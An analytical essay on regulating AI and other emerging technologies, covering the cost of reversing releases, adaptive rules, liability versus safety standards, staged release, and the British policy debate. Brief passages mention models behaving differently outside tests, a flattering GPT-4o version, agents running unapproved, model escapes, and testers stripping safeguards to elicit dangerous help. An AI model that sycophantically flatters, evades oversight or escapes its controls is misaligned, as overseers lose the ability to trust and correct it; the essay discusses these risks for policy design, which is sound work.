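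In their model, nobody knows whether an activity is good for society until a company starts it. The regulator can block it at the start, or allow it, learn its effect and then decide whether to undo it at a cost of k. Let θ be the net benefit in the first period, which is negative if the activity is harmful, and let n be the length of the later period relative to the first. She will undo the activity only if the harm still to come, −nθ, is greater than k. If E again stands for the average, the value of allowing it is

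W = E[θ] + E[max(nθ, −k)].

She should block the activity at the start only if its expected effect is harmful and undoing it would cost more than a certain threshold. In the earlier example, a technology yields 10 a year for two years but has a one-in-ten chance of also doing 120 of harm a year. Its expected loss is 2 a year, but allowing it was worth 7 when withdrawing it cost nothing. If withdrawal costs k, allowing it is worth 7 − 0.1k, so the threshold is 70.

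So the regulator should allow the technology only if withdrawing it would cost less than 70. Above 110, she would leave even a harmful technology in place, because withdrawing it would cost more than the damage it would do in the second year. The threshold of 70 rises if the effects are more uncertain or the later period is longer, because what she learns is then worth more.

The prospect of a later review can make a company behave better. Ottaviani and Wickelgren suggest that Facebook limited the forwarding of WhatsApp messages, which can spread misinformation, partly to win officials' goodwill. But the prospect of review also gives a company a reason to make its activity harder to undo. Facebook began to integrate its systems with WhatsApp's, which would make a breakup costlier, though in November 2025 a judge rejected the Federal Trade Commission's case for one anyway. An AI developer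 could do the same by encouraging hospitals to build its model into their record systems before a regulator finishes examining it.

### When to promise not to reopen a decision

The threat of withdrawal can also deter companies from launching something useful. Suppose a tool has an 80% chance of bringing society 10 a year for two years, of which the developer keeps 2 a year. It has a 20% chance of doing net harm of 20 a year instead, though the developer would still earn its 2. The expected value to society is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 a year, so the tool is worth launching.

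If a withdrawal costs 19 and the developer has to pay, the regulator will withdraw a harmful tool after the first year, because that avoids 20 of harm. The developer then expects to earn 2 in the first year and 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 in the second, minus 0.2 × 19 = 3.8 for a possible withdrawal. The expected loss is 0.2, so the developer never starts. If the regulator promises not to reopen her decision, the developer expects to earn 4, and society expects to gain 8.

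Guaranteeing the developer 1 in compensation for a forced withdrawal would be slightly better. The developer would then break even, and the expected value to society would be 8.2 because the regulator could still remove a harmful tool. Ottaviani and Wickelgren also consider compensation the best solution, and they treat a promise not to force withdrawal as a substitute where compensation is not feasible.

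Such a promise makes sense only if society can bear the worst outcome. If the harmful version of the tool did 50 of net harm a year, the average result would be a net loss of 2 a year, and society would be better off without the tool than with one nobody could withdraw. For the same reason, a regulator should not make this promise about an AI system that might do catastrophic harm.

### Hosted models, built-in models and published weights

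The cost of undoing a release depends heavily on how the developer supplies the model. The figures below use illustrative costs and the example with 120 of possible harm.

| How people get the model | What a withdrawal involves | Cost of undoing | Value of allowing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the developer's own computers | The developer switches back to an earlier version | 5 | 6.5 |
| Inside other companies' products | Many companies replace the model or do without it | 80 | −1 |
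| As published weights | Everyone who has a copy deletes it | Nobody can undo it | −4 |

A hosted model is most like Cruise's cars. In April 2025, OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day. But users can become attached to a model. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT that August, many protested, and the company brought it back within days.

If a hospital uses software built on another company's model, switching the model off could hurt patients. The developer may know only its direct customers, not the hospitals they supply. A regulator can make withdrawal less harmful by requiring developers to keep a list of customers and have an earlier version ready, and by requiring hospitals to practice working without the model.

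AI agents complicate shutdown because they keep running after the person who set them up has moved on. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a survey in which 82% of organisations had found unapproved agents running, though the figure is only a rough guide because a company that sells control tools commissioned the survey. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose giving every agent a named owner and an expiry date, after which it stops unless someone renews it.

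A developer cannot recall published weights the way a carmaker recalls cars for repair, because it cannot find every copy of the file. Italy's data-protection authority acted against DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025, but people in Italy could still download the company's models and run them on their own computers. Officials can ask websites to stop offering a dangerous model, which slows its spread but does not remove existing copies. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that decisions nobody can reverse have to be controlled before they are made.

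Ottaviani and Wickelgren assume that a regulator can learn nothing about an activity without allowing it. Under that assumption, their result appears to support publishing a model's weights whenever the expected effect is good, however hard publication is to undo. But a developer can learn a good deal by hosting the model first, so even an optimist may have reason to delay publishing the weights.

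### Rules that can change

Sometimes the rule itself needs correcting. In *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), Wiener treats regulation as a technology with benefits and risks of its own. He recommends adaptive rules as the default for emerging technologies, because regulators start with little information and the technology keeps changing. Agencies would check what a rule has achieved and update it in steps.

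Wiener cautions that trial and error is a poor way to learn about extreme risks, so he wants regulators to describe the worst cases in advance and use scenarios to plan for them. He adds that companies may get around a rule or provoke a backlash against it, so regulators should prepare to cope with harm as well as prevent it.

In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, published in The Regulatory Review, Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser argue that legislators can revise rules, so people are wrong to see only a choice between bad rules now and no rules. Early railway authorities worried that passengers would suffocate at more than 20 miles an hour and neglected the greater danger of exploding boilers. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser want agencies to keep collecting evidence while a rule is in force and to improve how they learn. They accept that this is difficult because agreement on a rule is hard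 to reach and institutions prefer stability.

Reuel and Undheim made a similar proposal in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (2024). They proposed that governments, companies and other groups adjust the rules together as the technology develops, but warned that this approach could lead to weak oversight, uncertainty and rules that serve the industry.

Legislators have several ways to make a rule easier to change:

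- **Scheduled review.** The law sets a date by which an agency must reconsider the rule.
- **Sunset clause.** The rule expires unless the legislature renews it. The US ban on many semi-automatic weapons ended this way in 2004, after ten years. Opponents of a rule then only have to block its renewal, so this suits emergency powers better than basic protections.
- **Delegated lists and thresholds.** The legislature lets an agency change the details. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can add uses to the high-risk list and change the threshold of 10²⁵ calculations without a new act.
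- **Independent accident investigation.** A separate body finds the cause of an accident and recommends changes, but has no power to punish. The US National Transportation Safety Board does this for aviation. It is independent of the FAA, so it could criticise the FAA's own assumptions after the 737 MAX crashes.

### Do scheduled reviews happen?

Since 1977, U.S. law has required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its air-quality limits for six common pollutants at least every five years. The table shows the EPA's final decisions on the limits set to protect health.

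| Pollutant | Years of decisions | Decisions that changed the standard | Longest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | 1979, 1993, 1997, 2008, 2015, 2020 | 4 of 6 | 14 years |
| Particles | 1987, 1997, 2006, 2012, 2020, 2024 | 5 of 6 | 16 years |
| Lead | 2008, 2016 | 1 of 2 | 30 years |
| Sulfur dioxide | 1996, 2010, 2019 | 1 of 3 | 25 years |
| Nitrogen dioxide | 1985, 1996, 2010, 2018 | 1 of 4 | 14 years |
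| Carbon monoxide | 1985, 1994, 2011 | 0 of 3 | 17 years |

Only two of the 24 decisions came within five years of the previous one for the same pollutant. The 1979 ozone decision met the law's first deadline, though, and the 2020 ozone decision was only about two months late. The average gap was about eleven and a half years, counting from the original standards.

Half of the completed reviews changed the standard, and the 2008 lead review cut the limit by 90%. Environmental groups had sued over the delay in that review, and a judge had set the EPA a deadline. A review date is therefore much more useful if outsiders can go to court to enforce it. Schrepel found that several EU digital laws contain wording that makes reviews optional, which would leave a court little to enforce.

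Eleven years between revisions would be far too long for AI. Delegated thresholds can change faster. California reviews the definitions in SB 53 every year, which is a more suitable interval, though an annual deadline will achieve little if nobody enforces it.

### The EU's amendment: learning or retreat?

The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems before they had applied. Supporters can call the delay learning, because the technical standards were not ready. The National Law Review reported that the amendment also banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. The ban strengthened the Act in response to a harm that had become much more visible since legislators wrote it.

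Others see the revision as a retreat. When the Commission announced its plan to revise the Act, commentators suspected it was giving in to the Trump administration, which had pressed for looser rules on large American AI companies. Groups such as European Digital Rights and Access Now warned that Europeans would lose hard-won protections. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser, writing before the amendment passed, were uneasy about how certain each side was. They regard changing a rule in light of better information as a normal part of regulation.

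By the time of the amendment, legislators had learned that their standards bodies were slow, which is a fair reason to postpone duties that depend on the standards. They did not yet know whether the duties reduce harm, because no company had had to follow them. The amendment also delays the collection of that evidence, since companies do not have to report serious incidents with high-risk systems until December 2027, even though they could report a death without a finished technical standard. A legislature that mainly wanted to learn would have kept the reporting duty on schedule and postponed the others. The ban on nudification apps is a better example of learning than the delay.

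### What frequent revision costs

Companies find it harder to plan when rules keep changing. A company that prepared for the EU's original deadline of August 2026 spent money earlier than a competitor that gambled on a delay, and has less reason to prepare early next time. An agency can reduce this uncertainty by announcing in advance when it will review a rule and what evidence would change it.

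Every review also gives lobbyists another chance to influence the rule, and large companies can afford to take part in all of them. In 2011, the EPA was about to tighten its ozone limit when President Obama told it to wait for the next scheduled review, citing the burden on a weak economy. The EPA did not finish that review until 2015. In November 2025, under a new administration, the agency asked a court to strike down the fine-particle limit it had set the year before. A rule that is easy to revise may therefore change because of an election as well as because of new evidence.

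Finally, an agency can learn only if it has people who understand the evidence. In 2018, the EPA dismissed a panel of outside experts helping it review the particle standards. It left the standards unchanged in 2020, then cut the annual limit for fine particles by a quarter in 2024, after further review. An agency for AI would need people who can check a developer's tests and notice when a threshold is out of date, but the developers it regulates can usually pay them far more.

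## Combining the forms of regulation

California's action against Cruise combined two forms of regulation: a permit that the state could suspend and crash reports from the company. But adding another form does not always help. A large fine can discourage a company from looking for faults, and strict tests can make it give up on a useful product. Economists have studied when the forms support each other and when they interfere with each other.

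### Safety rules and lawsuits together

A legislature can use Shavell's conditions to choose between safety rules and liability, but governments often use both for the same product. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) explained that this can make sense because, under negligence, a company often cannot tell how much care a court will demand, so it may take too little or too much.

Suppose an AI model will do $8 million of harm on average, and a $3 million filter would cut this to $2 million. The developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a court would blame it for leaving the filter out. Leaving it out has an expected cost to the developer of 0.3 × $8 million = $2.4 million, which is less than the filter's cost, so the developer leaves it out.

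Uncertainty can also make a developer overspend. Suppose the developer has installed the filter and is considering another, which costs $1 million and prevents only $500,000 of harm. If the developer thinks there is a 60% chance that a court would expect the second filter too, installing it saves 0.6 × $2 million = $1.2 million in expected liability, so the developer installs it even though it costs more than the harm it prevents.

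A safety rule that requires the $3 million filter prevents the worse of the two mistakes. Kolstad and colleagues concluded that the required minimum should be lower than it would be without liability, because the threat of lawsuits already makes some companies do more. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) reviews this work and notes that a mix of safety rules and liability does better when companies can escape lawsuits or nobody knows how courts will behave; both conditions apply to AI.

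### When to test, release and withdraw

Henry and colleagues also built a model of their own, in which people learn about a product both before and after its release:

1. The company pays for tests, and everyone sees the results. Each result raises or lowers the estimated probability that the product is good for society.
2. If the probability falls far enough, the company abandons the product. If it rises far enough, the company releases it.
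3. Once the product is on the market, it does good or harm every day. Evidence keeps arriving, perhaps at a different speed, and nobody has to pay for it directly.
4. If enough bad news accumulates, the product leaves the market for good.

A product can stay on the market with evidence that would have been too weak to justify its release. Let B be the yearly benefit if the product is good and H the yearly harm if it is bad. In the model, society should withdraw the product once the probability that it is good falls to

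z = bH / ((1 + b)B + bH),

where b is close to zero if evidence arrives quickly and large if it arrives slowly. Take a tool that brings society 10 a year if it is good and costs it 20 a year if it is bad. If people could learn nothing more, society should keep the tool only while the probability that it is good exceeds two-thirds. With b at 1, the threshold falls to a half, and with b at ¼ it falls to 29%. Fast surveillance therefore justifies keeping a doubtful product for longer, because the doubt will soon be gone. This would be bad advice for a system that could cause a catastrophe in a single day, since harm in the basic model builds up steadily.

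Suppose the developer earns 2 a year whether the tool is good or bad. Without regulation, it would skip the tests, release the tool at once and never withdraw it. If the law made it bear all the harm, it would earn 2 a year from a good tool and lose 20 a year from a bad one. Ignoring what it might still learn, it would then want to be 91% sure that the tool was good before releasing it, which is far more cautious than society needs it to be.

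A smaller penalty of 6 a year would leave the developer with 2 or −4, exactly a fifth of what society gains or loses, so the developer would withdraw the tool at the right time. But it would get only a fifth of the value of any information while paying the whole cost of the tests, so it would test too little and release too early.

A regulator's power to order a withdrawal has a different effect from liability, even if both remove the product at the same moment. With a withdrawal order, the company loses only its future sales, so it has more to gain from testing. It may also wait for better evidence before release, because a product released with strong evidence will probably stay on the market longer. Henry and colleagues find that if tests are cheap, companies release later under this power than under liability.

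The best mix depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the company. If that share is small, the regulator should set the approval and withdrawal thresholds where society would want them, and lawmakers should add liability mainly to stop companies from repeatedly testing poor products in the hope of a lucky result. If the share is large, as with a vaccine in a pandemic, companies already have too little reason to finish the tests. Lawmakers should then waive liability, and the regulator should approve the product on somewhat weaker evidence than would otherwise be ideal. Many governments did roughly this with Covid vaccines.

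In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that approval by the Food and Drug Administration protected the maker of a medical device from lawsuits under state law. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it refused drug companies the same protection, although under the model drugs seem to have the better claim to it because of their large health benefits.

AI developers could cite this result to argue for lenient approval and immunity from lawsuits, since much of the benefit of a good AI system goes to its users. However, "lenient" here means compared with the threshold society would choose if it also controlled the testing, so the result does not support approving untested products. The model also assumes that everyone sees the test results, but AI developers choose which results to publish. A developer that wants protection from lawsuits should at least have to publish all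 its test results.

If nobody can withdraw the product, society has to do all its learning before the release. In the example, the probability that the tool is good would then have to be at least two-thirds to justify releasing it, however good the surveillance was. If withdrawal is possible and tests are expensive, it can make sense to release the tool at a lower probability. Lenient approval is also much more dangerous if the release is irreversible, because no later decision can correct it, and liability can then influence the developer only before the release.

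### Who should look for harm

In that model, the company and the regulator learn the same things at the same time. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) examines which of them should look for harm. A company has limited staff and computing power, so the more of these it uses to look for harm, the less likely it is to finish the product. OpenAI, for example, promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on long-term risks, but the team never received it. The regulator in the paper's model can investigate only after the product reaches the market, and this also costs money.

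Whichever side, regulator or company, can evaluate a technology with less strain on its resources should do most of the evaluation. Figueroa and colleagues would give regulators that job for aircraft, because building one takes scarce engineers and a lot of capital, while the methods for evaluating it are well established. For digital platforms they would rely on companies, because outsiders find the harms hard to assess and a company can study them without slowing its work much. Gene editing is less clear, since the companies need every biologist they can hire and the agencies lack expertise. Frontier AI is probably in a similar position, which suggests that regulators and companies should share the work.

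A regulator who makes good decisions can remove a company's reason to look for harm in its product. Suppose the product earns the company 10. The regulator can investigate, fine the company for proven harm, or try to ban the product without proof.

If the expected harm is moderate, she sensibly leaves the product on the market while nobody knows how harmful it is. The company keeps its 10, and evidence could only lead to a fine. If the expected harm is large, she sensibly bans the product until somebody establishes how harmful it is, and then sets a fine equal to the company's profit. Evidence might get the product back on sale, but the company would earn nothing from it. In both cases, the company has no reason to investigate how harmful its product is.

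Lawmakers can restore the incentive to do research by letting the regulator make slightly worse decisions. If they cap the fine at 6, a company that does the research can keep 4. For moderate harms, they could let the regulator ban products that nobody has investigated, so that companies need evidence to stay on the market. Both changes are worthwhile only if the company's research is valuable enough to outweigh the worse decisions.

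Figueroa and colleagues assume that nobody can easily modify a product after discovering its harm, as with asbestos or thalidomide. This is wrong for most hosted AI models. OpenAI replaced its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, and discovering the fault before release would have saved the company trouble without forcing it to abandon the product. The assumption fits models with published weights much better.

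They also limit the regulator to fines, bans and her own investigations, but a legislature can order companies to investigate, as California's SB 53 partly does.

In their model, a company in a race spends less on looking for harm than a monopolist would, but several companies together may spend more. For AI, the public gets the full benefit of that spending only if companies share what they find, because a fault in one AI model may well exist in others.

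### Matching the forms to the surprise

Both models represent uncertainty with a probability or an average harm. A regulator of AI also has to consider why a system's behavior is unpredictable, because each form of regulation works better for some causes of unpredictability than for others.

| What nobody can predict | Design standard | Staged release | Liability | Surveillance and withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
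| Which single answer will be bad | Good: a cap on each action limits the damage of any one answer | Good: a few hundred users are enough to estimate the rate | Fair: works if each loss is large enough to sue over | Good: there are plenty of failures to count |
| A very rare failure | Good if the limit holds whatever the cause | Poor: early users will probably never see it | Fair: covers harm only up to what the developer can pay | Poor if the first failure is a catastrophe, otherwise fair |
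| A new ability after an update | Fair: the new ability may defeat an old limit | Fair: works only if the update goes back a stage | Fair: rewards retesting, unless a court calls the ability unforeseeable | Fair: someone has to record which version caused the harm |
| A use that nobody planned | Fair: limits on access still hold, but lists of approved uses do not | Fair: early users may want different things from later ones | Poor if the court blames the user | Good: new uses show up in the records |
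| Different behavior outside tests | Good if the model cannot change the limit | Good: early users provide real conditions | Good if strict. Under negligence, clean tests may excuse the developer | Good if officials measure the same behavior before and after release |

A regulator who fears one rare but enormous failure therefore has to rely mainly on design standards, while she can choose among all four forms when failures are frequent and small.

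### A robotaxi fleet

For robotaxis, regulators should rely mainly on surveillance with the power to suspend service, because crashes are easy to count and the cars are easy to stop.

Suppose a company starts with 100 cars in one city, each driving 100 miles a day. After 300 days, the fleet has driven three million miles. In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers would have had about 12 crashes serious enough to report to the police over that distance, and Waymo's cars about four. The regulator could let the company expand if its cars have had no more than six such crashes. A fleet that crashes as often as human drivers would have a 4% chance of passing, while a fleet that crashes as rarely as Waymo's would have a 90% chance.

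The company would have to report its mileage in each city every month, along with crashes and dangerous behavior such as passing a stopped school bus. Concealing an incident would be enough to suspend the permit. The company would install each major software update on a few cars before the rest. It would be strictly liable for crashes its cars cause and would have to carry insurance.

Three million miles would provide almost no evidence about deaths, so the regulator would have to keep comparing fatal crashes for years. The main remaining danger is that many cars fail at once. If an earthquake knocks out the traffic lights, thousands of cars may face a situation new to all of them and block streets that ambulances need.

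### An AI that prescribes medicine

Regulators should rely mainly on staged release for an AI that prescribes medicine, and the stages should depend on the drug as well as on the number of patients. Permission to prescribe acne creams, as in Utah's pilot, should not carry over to antibiotic pills or blood thinners. For each new group of drugs, a doctor should at first approve every prescription, and the software should be unable to send a pharmacy an order for a drug outside the permitted groups.

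Later, doctors can review a sample of the prescriptions, chosen to include the patients a mistake could harm most. Suppose the AI treats 1,000 patients a month, and 50 of them take several other medicines. A random 10% sample would take 100 reviews and include about a tenth of the serious mistakes. If doctors instead review all 50 of those patients and 5% of the rest, they do about 98 reviews. If half of the serious mistakes affect those 50 patients, these reviews will include about 52% of all serious mistakes, roughly five times as many as the random sample.

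The regulator should also compare pharmacy and hospital records for the AI's patients with those of similar patients who saw a doctor. Withdrawing the AI is fairly easy as long as doctors can take over its patients, so she should occasionally check that enough doctors are available.

Strict liability suits this case as long as the company cannot pass the cost to a clinic that had no way to find the fault. In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) argues that developers have far too much freedom to pass such costs to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less powerful and worse placed to prevent harm.

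This regime would be most likely to miss a mistake that doctors also make. For example, if the AI and its reviewers both prescribe too many antibiotics, they will agree with each other, the comparison with doctors' patients will look normal, and resistant bacteria will spread.

### A frontier model whose weights may be published

A frontier model needs controls before anyone outside the company uses it, so regulation should rely mainly on design standards. The developer would protect the weights from theft, test the model on isolated computers, and use controls that the model cannot change to limit what it can access. Independent testers would check those controls. The developer would report any escape, even if nobody was hurt.

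The developer would then offer the model from its own computers, first to users it had vetted and later to the public, with the most dangerous abilities restricted. Publishing the weights would be a separate decision that needs a regulator's approval. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no commonly adopted standard for when or how developers should publish advanced models, and proposed tiers in which openness depends on demonstrated safety.

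Suppose publishing a model would be worth $2 billion more to society than continuing to host it, but might lead to a disaster that costs $1 trillion. Publication is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of that disaster by less than 0.2 percentage points. No test can measure that increase, so the regulator should have testers try to get dangerous help from the model after removing its safeguards, training it further and giving it the best tools available, as a criminal might. The regulator should refuse publication if they succeed, and would have some reason to approve it if they fail.

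She would also learn from other companies' models. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, recommends audits of the most capable closed models because their abilities are a good indicator of what open models will later do. Such audits give a regulator some time to prepare, for example by having software companies fix the security holes that the closed models find.

Liability and surveillance are much less useful here, because a developer could not pay for a trillion-dollar disaster and cannot see what people do with their own copies of the model. The regime still fails if every tester misses an ability that somebody discovers after publication, or if a developer in another country publishes an equally dangerous model.

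### The British debate

That last problem is central to an argument in Britain, where most of the advanced models people use come from companies abroad. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth*, a report on AI safety that identifies ten gaps in British law.

Four of them limit what the government can find out. It has no legal power to demand access to models, no independent check on companies' safety claims, no mandatory incident reporting and too little protection for whistleblowers. *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes whistleblowers formerly at OpenAI and Anthropic telling the committee that they had left over safety concerns.

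Three more gaps concern the period before release. Nobody has defined which harms and risks are acceptable, developers don't have to provide evidence of safety, and controls on training and internal use are too weak. The remaining gaps are that there is no power to halt deployment, safeguards for irreversible releases are weak, and arrangements for liability and compensation are poor.

The committee thinks that filling them may take five approaches at once:

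- specific laws against known risks
- a legal duty on developers to prevent harm
- digital rights, with remedies for people whose rights a company violates
- criminal penalties for misusing models
- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety.

Specific laws depend most on forecasts. A duty to prevent harm could cover unforeseen harm, but only if Parliament says what developers must do about dangers they cannot foresee. If courts ask only whether the developer took reasonable care against foreseeable harm, the duty, like negligence, will not cover harm that nobody could foresee.

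The UK government has rejected one of the central ideas, a legal duty to have models tested independently before release. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, opposes such a duty and says that no country could pass the law alone. On December 6, he told the BBC that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it legislated. Officials also worry that the UK's AI Security Institute would lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes Reynolds as saying that removing the risks is "not as easy" as passing a law.

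Reynolds has a point about access. The institute tests models because companies let it, and its findings are valuable. It recently found that two OpenAI tools had broken its hardest hacking test in five hours, which British banks and hospitals would want to know early. Britain is also a smaller market than the EU, so a company would lose less by staying away.

The evidence that regulation drives models away is weaker. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026), a critic of new powers, cites research that found companies had delayed or withheld 11% of model releases in the EU and 7% in Britain, compared with the United States. Britain had no law on frontier models, so most of the EU figure may have other causes. Both figures also include models that were only delayed. Neither shows how companies would react to compulsory testing.

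One country can do some things alone, since even a single state, California, has a law that binds several leading developers. Reynolds's claim that one country can do nothing is more defensible if he means compulsory independent tests before release, which none of the American laws requires.

The government's position has been less settled than his remarks suggest. In September, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to the committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October, according to Smith, it proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and punish those that refuse. The clause could apply to a foreign developer if a British energy company or data center used its model.

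### What a regulator needs to make a mix work

Reynolds's objection applies to some of the committee's ten gaps much more than to others. A company might keep a model out of Britain to avoid months of compulsory tests, but it is unlikely to do so merely because its British employees can safely report a danger or because it has to send the government an incident report that California already requires.

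**Expertise.** An agency that cannot judge a developer's tests should rely more on rules it can check, such as an enforced spending limit, proof of insurance or a count of crashes. Britain is better placed than most countries because the AI Security Institute already employs specialists. But the institute is not a regulator, and making it one might make companies less open with it. Parliament could keep the testers separate from the officials who impose penalties, as the United States separates its accident investigators from the FAA, but require the testers to report any serious danger.

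Voluntary access to models works until a company refuses, which it is most likely to do when the test results would be embarrassing. A reserve legal power would let the government demand access from a company that stopped cooperating, and would change little for those that continued. Some companies may dislike even a reserve power, so Parliament should limit what testers can ask for and protect trade secrets.

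**Jurisdiction.** Britain cannot easily inspect a laboratory in California or China, but it can set conditions for selling AI in Britain, as Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, replied to Reynolds. Those conditions don't restrict model weights that anyone can download, which Chinese developers increasingly offer. But a regulator can still limit what a downloaded model is allowed to control in a British hospital or bank.

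This suits Reynolds's argument, described in EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026), that existing regulators should oversee AI in their own industries. Those regulators know where a failure would do the most harm, but the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that no single body coordinates them, which leaves gaps between their responsibilities. Rules for users also place duties on the people who know least about the model, so the developer should at least have to tell them about its known faults.

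**Competition between states.** Reynolds sees the race between the United States and China as much of the problem, and each country does have a reason to go easy on its own developers. A smaller country fears that a company will leave. If complying with a country's tests costs a developer $30 million a year and it earns only $20 million there, it will leave. If five such countries accept the same tests, the developer can earn $100 million for the same $30 million, and it will stay.

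The committee wants Britain to use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to pursue a convention on AI safety in 2027. Shared tests would be a useful and fairly modest part of the convention. Each country would then depend on the others' testers, so they would also need a way to stop accepting results from a country whose testers pass every system.
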